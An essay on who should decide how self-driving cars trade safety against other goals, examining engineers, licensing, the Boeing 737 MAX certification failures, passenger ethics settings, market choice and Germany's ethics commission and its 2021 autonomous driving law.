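The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger have described technological innovation as a social experiment since the late 1970s, because nobody fully knows what a new product will do until people are using it. They concluded that engineers need something like the public's informed consent. Whitbeck explains that they compare the public to a patient receiving an experimental treatment rather than a volunteer in a clinical trial. The treatment meets a practical need but may carry unforeseen risks. The doctor has to explain the benefits, risks and alternatives, and then the patient decides.

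The comparison fits Tempe, where Uber tested unfinished software among people who had not agreed to take part. Getting their agreement would have been harder than getting a patient's. Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, distinguish the person who decides to take a risk, the person who may suffer harm and the person who may benefit. A patient who consents to a treatment can be all three. In the left turn, the three are usually an engineer, a pedestrian and a passenger. Each patient can also decide separately whether to accept a treatment, but a city can't keep the cars away from only the pedestrians who object to them.

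Martin and Schinzinger suggested "proxy groups" of people similar to those a new technology would greatly affect. A group of pedestrians, cyclists and passengers could look at the figures for left turns and say what it would accept. This would avoid giving every resident a veto. But a pedestrian outside the group has not agreed herself, so she could still ask why the group's agreement should bind her.

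Ordinary driving seems acceptable without any such procedure. Ross and Athanassoulis suggest this is because almost everyone benefits from it, society regards it as indispensable and road users share the risk. A robotaxi fleet might eventually meet these conditions, but many people who cross the street in front of its cars have never ridden in one. If Martin and Schinzinger are right, engineers have broader duties than the codes suggest, including a duty to explain their experiment to the people it affects. Those people, or somebody entitled to speak for them, have the authority to approve it.

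### Who enforces the bargain?

A medical board can end a doctor's career, but engineering societies have much less power over their members. Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote in 1992 that the societies generally did not enforce their codes and that most engineers had no licence to lose. Most US states still do not require a licence for many engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products. Even voluntary licensing has failed in software, where the council that prepares the US licensing exams introduced an exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. IEEE and ACM can discipline their members, but a programmer can write driving software without joining either.

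Most engineers are also employees, and their employers can punish them for doing what the codes ask. In an NSPE ethics case, "Engineer A" rejected a shipment of a product, but a supervisor who was also a professional engineer overruled the decision. Engineer A complained to senior management, was fired for insubordination and then told a federal agency about the danger to the public. NSPE's code supports reporting such dangers to the proper authorities, but NSPE can't make a company rehire anyone. IEEE offers even less help. Its *Ethics Reporting Line* is for complaints about IEEE's own activities. IEEE will not review complaints about its members' employers, and tells members to seek their own counsel or consult the employer.

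For *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 experts on autonomous vehicles working in Switzerland about how they saw their own responsibility. The interviews took place between March 2022 and February 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Nine of the experts had programmed an autonomous vehicle's decision-making or helped develop another part of one. Eight worked more generally on automation and control, and the others included professors, company leaders and senior regulators. The researchers chose participants for their expertise and found some through referrals. They kept interviewing until they stopped hearing anything new, then did two more interviews to make sure.

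Twelve of the 24 experts thought they would bear some moral responsibility as programmers or designers, while five denied having any. Two thought their personal moral outlook would be a suitable guide for programming a car's behaviour in a collision, four were unsure and eight disagreed. One programmer would refuse to program such a dilemma without clear guidelines. Seventeen wanted an ethical framework for this work, and 14 wanted a wide range of people to help write it.

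This was a small sample from a country with a small autonomous vehicle industry, so it can't show what engineers at Waymo or Baidu think. The questions also concentrated on collisions, where the moral problem is obvious. The same experts might feel able to decide how large a gap a car needs before it turns, which affects far more journeys. But many of them did not claim the moral competence that would justify leaving such matters to them. Milford and colleagues recommend ethics training and clear guidance from policymakers. Training might help engineers notice moral choices and think about them carefully, but they would still be making those choices for other people.

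### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some aviation engineers exercise authority delegated to them by a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, allows selected employees of manufacturers to check on its behalf that designs comply with safety rules. At Boeing, these engineers represented the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings activated it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

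Official investigators criticised both Boeing and the FAA. In October 2019 a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

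The transportation committee of the House of Representatives published its own findings in September 2020. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also reported a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

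These engineers had more support than most, including recognised expertise, an official duty to check safety and a regulator they could report to, yet this did not reliably outweigh their dependence on their employer. Delegation doesn't always end this way. The FAA had used it for decades while US air travel became very safe, and it does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft itself. But the engineers' authority came from the FAA, which could not supervise how they used that authority without knowing what MCAS did.

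Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere with that work. The act also limits the FAA's ability to delegate approval of critical design features and legally protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations.

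These reforms helped but did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs. The FAA still relies on Boeing's staff. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some of the certificates that clear finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to fly, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

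### Stronger licences and protected dissent

A defender of the bargain can reply that these are failures of enforcement that better institutions could correct. A state could require a licensed engineer to approve every release of driving software, just as licensed engineers sign and seal the plans for many buildings and bridges. The engineer could lose her licence for approving careless work, and the law could protect her job if she refused to approve a release. ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field was too immature for a licence to guarantee reliable software. Even if that is still true, licensing would identify a person who has to answer for each release and has something to lose.

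Recent legislation has focused on protecting dissent, especially at AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at large AI developers if they report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to protect AI workers more generally when they report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public.

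Laws of this kind could help an engineer who knows about a concealed danger, as some at Boeing did. They would help less with the left turn, because a setting that injures a few dozen people a year across a huge fleet may break no law, fall far short of a catastrophe, and leave the company with nothing to conceal.

Suppose all these reforms succeeded, and a licensed engineer had to approve the software for the fleet. The company offers her two versions. One makes every left turn, and the other avoids the worst junctions, which adds 67,000 hours of travel for each injury prevented. Both work as described, and the company has published accurate figures for each. Her professional duty would require her to reject a faulty version or a false figure, but it doesn't determine which of these two the city should have. She could decline to work on the first version herself. If she used her licence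 to block it because she preferred the second, she would be imposing her own trade-off between travel time and injuries on everyone in the city, and nobody could fire her for it.

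## Could companies, owners or users decide instead?

The licensed engineer works for a company that sells cars or rides to customers who can go elsewhere. Perhaps the company or its customers have the right to decide, even though she does not. In 2017 the philosopher Dominic Martin considered who should decide how machines make morally difficult choices: the machine's maker, its users, society collectively, or other machines built for the purpose. He found shortcomings in each option and concluded that different options suit different machines and situations.

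People still influence decisions that are left to machines. Martin points out that a car that "teaches itself" may still reflect its maker's influence over how it learns, or its users' habits if it learns from them. A car that learned from an owner who speeds would speed too. In a WardsAuto article, a team at the chipmaker Intel reported that potential passengers often said they wanted a car to drive as they did, and to follow or break traffic laws as they would.

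Martin thinks a society may find it easier to decide collectively how autonomous vehicles should behave than how human drivers should. But anyone who uses a poll to decide this has to choose whom to ask and what to do if the answers show no clear trend. Makers and users don't need such a procedure, because they already influence how the cars behave by designing and buying them.

### The tunnel problem

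The Canadian philosopher Jason Millar made the best-known case for letting users decide. In *An ethical dilemma* (2014), published on the robotics news site Robohub, he imagined a passenger in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips. The car can go straight and kill the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill the passenger. An override button might not help because the passenger may not have time to react, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics notes, so somebody has to choose in advance.

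Millar thinks this choice has no objectively correct answer, and that for the passenger it is an end-of-life decision. In medicine, such decisions normally belong to the patient, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation even if the doctor disagrees. Doctors once made many of these choices themselves, a practice now rejected as paternalism. Millar calls the car a "moral proxy" because it carries out a moral decision on behalf of whoever made it. If the company's engineers fixed the answer, the car acts for them, even though the passenger's life is at stake. A very old passenger might rather die than let the car kill a child. Millar wants designers to ask users only when the stakes for them are high enough, just as hospitals don't seek separate consent for every minor step in a treatment.

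Robohub put the problem to its readers and published the results in *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Of the 113 people who answered, 64% wanted the car to go straight on. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% the manufacturer or designer. According to Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), most of the reasons for choosing the passenger concerned freedom, and about a tenth concerned ownership. Supporters of lawmakers mentioned impartiality, democratic legitimacy and the need for consistent rules, while most supporters of manufacturers cited the manufacturers' expertise.

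The respondents were self-selected readers of a robotics site, and 93 of them were men. The 12% who chose manufacturers were about 14 people. Millar later reported in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* that 77% of participants had denied engineers the moral authority to decide. That figure equals the combined support for passengers and lawmakers, so it seems to come from a question about who should decide, which differs slightly from asking whether engineers have moral authority. He also warned designers not to read too much into such polls. The wording of the question also affects the results. When the same group later asked for a general rule about unavoidable crashes, Robohub reported that 52% wanted to minimise overall harm and only 13% favoured protecting passengers at pedestrians' expense.

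A more basic problem with the medical comparison is that the child's life is also at stake. A patient may refuse an operation but can't order a surgeon to save him by taking a stranger's heart. Respect for the passenger's autonomy is therefore a good reason to let him choose to hit the wall, but a poor reason to let him choose to hit the child. Millar himself later proposed the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral situation a technology affects, such as the partner of a patient with an implanted heart device. The child seems to be one, although nobody could ask her to choose a setting.

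### A dial for passengers

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) considers giving drivers a dial to choose their self-driving car's moral theory. The simplest version has three settings. The altruistic setting sacrifices the passenger to save other people, the egoistic setting does the reverse, and the impartial setting counts every life equally.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so they also describe a dial that varies continuously. Suppose the passenger's life counts *k* times as much as a pedestrian's. Let *p* be the probability that swerving kills the passenger, and *q* the probability that going straight kills the pedestrian. The car swerves if

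*kp* < *q*.

In one of their examples, the passenger counts his own life 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing him, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The car swerves because 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75, which is less than 0.9. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. A passenger who set *k* at 99 would make the car kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 2% risk of his own death.

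Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow such extreme selfishness. They think regulators or courts would have to decide how far the dial may turn, and that a manufacturer would be liable if its dial allowed an illegal setting. Insurers would presumably charge selfish passengers more. So even the dial's defenders would let users choose only within limits set by others. The dial also has no bearing when the passenger is safe and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. In that case, they would have the car minimise deaths, whatever the passenger preferred.

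Contissa and colleagues' main legal argument for the dial concerns necessity, a defence that can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a serious and immediate danger. A human driver who stays on course to save his own life may be able to use it, even if pedestrians die. A programmer may not be able to, because he was never in danger. Giving the choice back to the passenger could therefore restore the defence. But a passenger who sets the dial before leaving home isn't in immediate danger either. They reject another possible defence, that the car merely continued on its course, because the passenger chose the setting in advance. Even where necessity applies, it only spares the passenger punishment. He might still have to pay damages, and the pedestrian would have just as much reason to object.

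### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would make people less safe, including the people who chose selfish ones. Their example has three people in two cars. *Autonomous cars*, Pan's 2022 slides on their paper, gives one expected death under a mandatory setting that minimises harm and 1.5 under selfish personal settings.

These figures follow if one person travels alone in one car and the other two share another, with everyone equally likely to be the one alone. The cars are in an unavoidable crash that will kill the occupants of one of them, and either car's software is equally likely to decide which. If both cars minimise deaths, the lone traveller always dies. If both protect their own occupants, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths.

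The same assumptions give the chance that one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, dies in such a crash:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the others do, Johanna is safer with the selfish setting. But the others can reason the same way, and if everyone does, each person's risk is one half instead of one third. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mandatory setting solves it by removing the selfish option. Carmakers could in principle agree on a standard themselves, but Gogoll and Müller doubt that competitors around the world would do so, especially if buyers disliked the result.

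The argument depends on everyone being equally likely to travel alone. Someone who always travels alone would die in all of these crashes under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them if everybody were selfish, so she has no selfish reason to accept the conclusion. A pedestrian who never rides has no setting to give up in exchange for anyone else's restraint. A single rule could still be fair to both of them, but showing that requires more than an appeal to each person's interests. Showing that the rule is fair also would not settle who is entitled to impose it.

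*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory, because either kind programs a car to choose one human life over another. Leaving them out would spare designers from ranking lives in a crash, but the car would still need rules for its speed, distance from cyclists and left turns, which also affect who gets hurt.

### What people would buy

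In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested whether people would buy the self-driving cars they thought were morally right. The researchers ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 with a total of 1,928 US residents. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

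In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian, which is roughly the choice in Millar's tunnel case.

The third survey asked participants to imagine riding with another person, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car programmed to make that sacrifice was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points between algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only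 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

Regulation could close this gap by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that too. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such regulation could lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

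An invented example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose AVs that always protect their passengers prevent 90 of every 100 deaths that human drivers would have caused on the same journeys, and AVs that minimise deaths prevent 91. Requiring the second kind would then save lives only if it reduced the use of AVs by less than about 1.1%. In this example, whether people use AVs affects the number of deaths much more than which crash rule the cars follow.

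The surveys measured what people said about imaginary self-driving cars whose outcomes were known for certain, before most of them could have ridden in a real one. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans, and Bonnefon and colleagues thought opinions might change. The surveys still give a reason to doubt that purchases reveal what people think is right. A buyer might choose the protective car for his family while believing that everyone, including himself, should have to drive the other kind. A company would then be wrong to treat his purchase as a vote for protective cars.

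### Consent from people who bought nothing

Buying a car can be a form of consent. If a company explains that its car sometimes sacrifices its occupants, and a buyer chooses it over a safer alternative, he has a weaker complaint when it does. His consent counts for less if the company never disclosed this or if every competitor's car does the same. It also doesn't cover his passengers, some of whom may be children.

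A robotaxi's user doesn't own it and has little control over it. Waymo bars riders from using the steering wheel or sitting in the driver's seat, according to Freethought Blogs' *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?* (2024). Robotaxis also drive many miles empty between rides, when there is no user to choose a setting.

Even perfectly informed buyers could consent only for themselves. The bioethicist John Harris argues that drivers of driverless cars are not entitled to impose risk or death automatically on innocent road users. A pedestrian has no contract with the company that she could end if its cars pass too close, and staying indoors to avoid them would be a heavy burden. She also can't easily pay the company for more caution, because it can't program its cars to be careful only around her. Her payment would mostly protect strangers, who would have little reason to contribute.

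Benefiting from safer cars does not mean agreeing to the company's most profitable setting, just as it did not mean agreeing to the engineers' preferred one. So consent through purchase can't be defended by saying that most pedestrians are also passengers, or will be, and gain when safer cars replace human drivers. Contissa and colleagues expect that if producers chose the settings, market pressure would favour passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent.

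### The case for the market

Markets still have advantages over a single public decision. The night-shift nurse could choose a fast service and the parent a cautious one, without either having to outvote the other. Companies that tried different designs would also discover things that no committee could have predicted. Martin cites the philosopher Ian Carter's argument that governments often can't foresee a technology's harms, and so should interfere as little as possible during its development unless there are clear signs of serious danger. This is a reasonable defence of experiments whose risks fall on willing customers, but it is weaker for tests like Uber's in Tempe, where it was foreseeable that a car might fail to brake for a pedestrian.

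Liability can make a company take account of people who aren't its customers. Suppose, in the left-turn example, that an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20 and the company must pay $5 million for each injury. Avoiding the worst junctions adds 67,000 passenger hours, worth about $1.3 million, per injury prevented. Avoiding the remaining turns adds 600,000 hours, worth $12 million. The company would save money by avoiding only the worst junctions, and no official would have to tell it which those were. But the $5 million figure came from outside the market, and at $1 million per injury the same company would make every turn. Compensating a pedestrian after an injury also doesn't show that she had to accept the risk.

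The market is best suited to choices whose downsides fall almost entirely on the people who make them. Companies and passengers can settle the temperature of the cabin, how gently the car accelerates on an empty road, and whether a scenic route is worth the fare. Passengers can also choose to take more care than the rules require. An adult travelling alone could reasonably set the car to hit the tunnel wall, and a company could offer a route without unprotected left turns to anyone willing to accept a trip two minutes longer. But if enough passengers chose that route, the people living along it might want a say too.

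## What does approval by an expert panel add?

A government can ask a panel of experts to judge the design choices in automated cars before companies put the cars on the road. In July 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to draw up guidelines for the industry. It published 20 rules in June 2017, and parliament wrote some of them into law four years later.

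### Fourteen experts and 20 rules

Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other 13 members included several more lawyers, a philosopher, a business ethicist, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a specialist in technology assessment, and the heads of a consumer federation and a motoring club. A senior executive from Daimler and one from Volkswagen were also members. No member came from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists.

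According to the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), five working groups prepared the material, and Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, chaired the one on unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times in Berlin. Members also rode in experimental cars from several manufacturers, and in January 2017 they questioned outside experts, including philosophers, a data-protection official and a director of the carmakers' association.

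Most of the rules deal with safety, liability and data. Driving systems need an official licence, and the authorities should grant one only if a system is expected to do less harm than human drivers. Manufacturers have to keep improving systems they have already sold. Designers should use every technical option to prevent dilemmas, and cars should drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users".

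The commission did not take that last requirement so literally as to forbid every unprotected left turn. When it discussed whether drivers should be able to override an automated car, it wrote that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, and that such decisions require "a process of weighing-up based on democracy and fundamental rights". It also asked how much safer than a human driver a system must be before society accepts it, but gave no figure.

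### The rules on unavoidable crashes

Rules 7 to 9 cover crashes that a car can no longer avoid. Under Rule 7, the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The members knew of awkward cases, such as a collision with a road tanker that causes an oil spill. They kept the simple rule because cars could not follow a more refined one.

Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. According to the commission, no way of programming a car to handle these is beyond ethical question. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find him not culpable. The court decides afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide in advance for every car and road.

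Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Christoph Lütge, the commission's business ethicist, defended these rules in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with his university, TUM. He said a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not choose by age, even though most human drivers probably would. He also discussed a case much like Millar's tunnel, in which a child appears on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop, and the car cannot stop in time. He said programmers cannot decide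 to sacrifice the driver, so the car should simply brake as hard as it can.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the end of Rule 9. The driver helped create the danger by travelling in the car, and the child arguably did not, yet braking in a straight line leaves the child to bear whatever danger remains. The commission's commentary contains the same tension. The commission refuses to make a car's occupants give up their lives for others, but then repeats that those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved. Distinguishing between steering a car at someone and failing to steer away could resolve the tension, but Rule 9 does not mention that distinction.

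### Where the members disagreed

The commission had most trouble deciding whether the number of people saved should matter. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even to save many more people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent passengers merely as a means. Members asked whether the same reasoning rules out steering a car towards one person to avoid five.

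They thought it important that the passengers on the plane are identifiable people, whereas nobody knows in advance whom a car's software will harm. They compared the software to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who those few will be. Programming a car to minimise the number of victims could therefore respect human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure".

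This condition is much stricter than a requirement to reduce deaths. Consider a hypothetical city where 60% of residents usually travel in company, 40% usually travel alone, and everyone has a 10-in-a-million chance of dying in traffic each year. A rule that steers cars away from groups lowers the risk to 6 in a million for those who usually travel in company but raises it to 11 in a million for those who usually travel alone. The average risk falls from 10 to 8 in a million, so a fifth fewer people die, but the rule still fails the commission's test because it makes solitary pedestrians less safe. To pass, a company would need to know who bears the risk as well as how large it is.

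Even with this condition, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It said a different answer might be right when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, but its members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study.

Lütge told TUM that the members had debated the matter at length and concluded that "one can justify a reduction in the number of casualties". He added that the severity of injuries matters too, so a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several. His account of Rule 9 is fair but omits what the members left unresolved. The published report is more useful to an engineer or a legislator because it shows where 14 well-informed people stopped agreeing.

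### What parliament took from the rules

In March 2021 the German government sent parliament a bill on autonomous driving, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It became law that July. The Act lets cars drive themselves, with nobody at the wheel, in areas that the authorities have approved. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires such cars to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

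1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to different legally protected interests is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority.
3. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

In its official reasons, the government cites the commission and repeats its examples of personal characteristics. But parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, and it did not require cars to protect the larger group either. The government considered a general rule more suitable, arguing that nobody could regulate dilemmas case by case because any list would have gaps. A 2022 decree added that a car must not treat the safety of people outside it as less important than that of its occupants. It responded to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars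 would put their occupants first.

Lütge himself thinks the Act leaves too much open. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and Lütge ask whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic under the Act. If it doesn't, the Act could allow a car to aim for a jaywalker to spare someone who is crossing legally. They also want a clear statement on whether the number of potential victims matters. They argue that public bodies should answer these questions, because companies "lack the moral legitimacy" to do so where there is no clear ethical answer.

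A manufacturer is still free to choose whom a car puts at risk, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a car cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, each of five pedestrians has a 20% chance of dying, which makes one expected death. If it swerves, a sixth pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying, which makes 0.9 expected deaths. A company that minimises expected deaths would have the car swerve, while one that limits the greatest risk to any one person would keep it in its lane. Both approaches aim to reduce harm, put human life first and ignore personal characteristics, so section 1e seems to permit either.

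The authorities may be unable to check even the conditions that parliament set. A manufacturer must declare that its vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. According to the official reasons in the Bundestag document, this declaration is enough for a transitional period wherever the authorities cannot yet test a requirement themselves.

### Who should settle the hardest cases?

Lando Kirchmair, a legal scholar, argues that the Act avoids the hardest cases. His main example is a car that will kill five people unless it swerves and kills one. If the state forbids swerving, it lets five people die whom the car could have saved. If the state requires swerving, it shares responsibility for the death of the person the car hits. If the state sets no rule, the manufacturer makes the choice.

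Kirchmair thinks the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights neither forbids nor requires cars to protect the larger group, though he leans towards protecting it. He points out that real cars would usually compare probabilities of avoiding harm rather than choose certain deaths, so the hijacked plane is a poor model. He also thinks laws for software must be more precise than laws for people and may need to contain numbers.

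He is right that if legislatures say nothing, companies decide. But a legislature could set a rule without ranking the five against the one, for instance by requiring cars to brake in their lane. Jan Hölzer, who works on the ethics of technology in Hamburg, recommends braking as the default in *Enter Technico* (2025). In the example above, braking would save the sixth pedestrian but slightly raise the expected number of deaths. That is also a moral choice, but current cars could carry it out more reliably, since they cannot always tell how many people are in front of them.

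An expert group appointed by the European Commission, which reported in September 2020 on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, said less about dilemmas than the German panel had. The group thought a car might have difficulty switching from its normal way of minimising risk to special rules for a dilemma. It therefore declined to prescribe a solution for every dilemma and called for the public to help find answers. The group claimed less authority for experts than the German panel had, but its report gives less help to a manufacturer that needs to release software soon.

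Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, explain how public opinion could help settle such cases. They adopt a method that the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane developed. Researchers collect people's preferences and filter out those that reflect bias or a badly designed question. A policy then has more support the better it fits both the remaining preferences and serious moral theories. Paulo and Kirchmair reject the views that moral theorists should decide alone and that the majority is automatically right.

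The method still depends on experts, who choose the theories and decide which preferences count as biased. Hölzer welcomes the attention to public opinion but objects that Paulo and Kirchmair say too little about how to balance preferences against theories when the two conflict.

Hölzer also found what looks like a serious error in the evidence for the book's central claim, that most people want to protect the larger group. The book cites a survey in which respondents could choose to treat both groups equally, and reports that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives while 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer says the survey's supplementary data appear to give these figures the other way round. If so, most respondents chose equality over saving more lives.

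### What experts agree on in ordinary driving

Dilemmas are rare, so agreement among experts would be more useful if it extended to everyday driving. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement on everyday cases. They note that the European group's advice on dilemmas assumes that a crash is already unavoidable.

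The researchers invited 35 experts on automated vehicles, and 18 agreed to an online interview. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, in fields that included motion planning, vehicle safety, psychology, ethics and law. All but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers found them through their own professional networks and referrals, so the group may think more alike than experts in general.

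First, the experts said what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Their answers fell into 13 categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local custom and the environment. Then they watched a video in which a passenger is on the way to an important meeting and the car catches up with a cyclist going half as fast. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. The experts had to predict what would happen next and explain why.

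Several went further and said that the car *should* overtake, for reasons such as smoother traffic and less stress for a cyclist with a car close behind. Only one, who was also the only expert on the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that it should stay behind the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues derived three principles from the answers. A car should always put safety first. It should act pragmatically when strict obedience to the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided that it remains fully safe. It should obey the law by default, with carefully limited exceptions.

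The experts did agree on "safety first", but that does not settle much. One thought safety required the car to stay behind the cyclist, and another thought it required the car to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic. Another observed that a car which insisted on zero risk might never move. Like the duty in engineers' codes to hold safety paramount, "safety first" does not specify how to trade safety against other goals in the left turn.

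The second principle also conflicts with German law. Section 1e requires a car to obey the traffic rules. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must stop safely and may ask a human supervisor to approve a way round. A car behind a slow cyclist can continue lawfully, so it would have to stay there. If a panel of experts told manufacturers to let cars cross the line to overtake, it would be setting aside a rule that public authorities had made, even if the experts were right that overtaking is better for everyone on that road.

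### Is anyone an expert on values?

A defender of panels could reply that some people are better than others at moral questions. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, knows the facts and has time to think is more likely than other people to reach a sound conclusion. The German commission's discussion of the hijacked plane supports him to some extent, because someone new to the subject could easily miss the important difference between killing identifiable passengers and programming a car before anyone knows who the victims will be.

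But specialists who are skilled in argument still reach different conclusions. In 1985 Judith Jarvis Thomson, one of the philosophers who made the trolley problem famous, held that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. By 2008 she had changed her mind. A panel that asked her how to program a car would have received different advice depending on the year. Her reasons were worth reading both times, but her expertise did not make either answer binding on people who disagreed. Choosing a panel for its moral record would also be hard because, as Viehoff argued, people can judge such a record only by their own moral views.

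Some members of the German commission had a different kind of expertise. Di Fabio had been a judge on the court that interprets Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. When the commission wrote Rule 9, which bans cars from ranking people by age or disability, it could appeal to a commitment the country had already made, and a constitutional lawyer knows more than most citizens about such a question. That commitment justifies the ban better than the members' personal opinions would. The constitution helps much less with the left turn, because it doesn't specify how many hours of travel are worth one injury.

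The commission itself saw that a correct answer would not be enough. It wrote that if a programmer decided in advance whether a driver should die to save some children, the decision might be ethically correct, but it "remains an external decision", made by somebody else about that driver's life. A panel's decision, even if correct, would also be made by somebody else.

### Where could a panel get a mandate?

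Approval by a panel is still worth more than a company's own assurance. The German commission combined knowledge that no single engineer has, and it published its reasons, so outsiders could criticise them. It was also more independent than a carmaker's ethics department, though two of its members worked for companies that its rules would affect. Those two could tell the others what was technically feasible, but they helped decide how much to demand of their employers.

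Approval by an expert panel does not give the panel a right to decide for people who reject its conclusions. Estlund's objection that being an expert does not make someone boss applies equally to 14 experts. The commission lacked a mandate, meaning authorisation from someone entitled to decide for the public.

Appointment by a minister gives a panel some democratic legitimacy. Dobrindt belonged to a government that answered to an elected parliament, and he could properly ask the commission for advice. But his request did not entitle the commission to issue binding rules, and its members were not elected. A minister can also influence the result by choosing who sits on the panel. The government had an interest in the industry's success, and warned in its 2021 bill that further delay would endanger Germany's leading position in automated driving. A minister who had appointed a cyclists' representative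 and one fewer car executive might have received different rules on protecting people outside the car.

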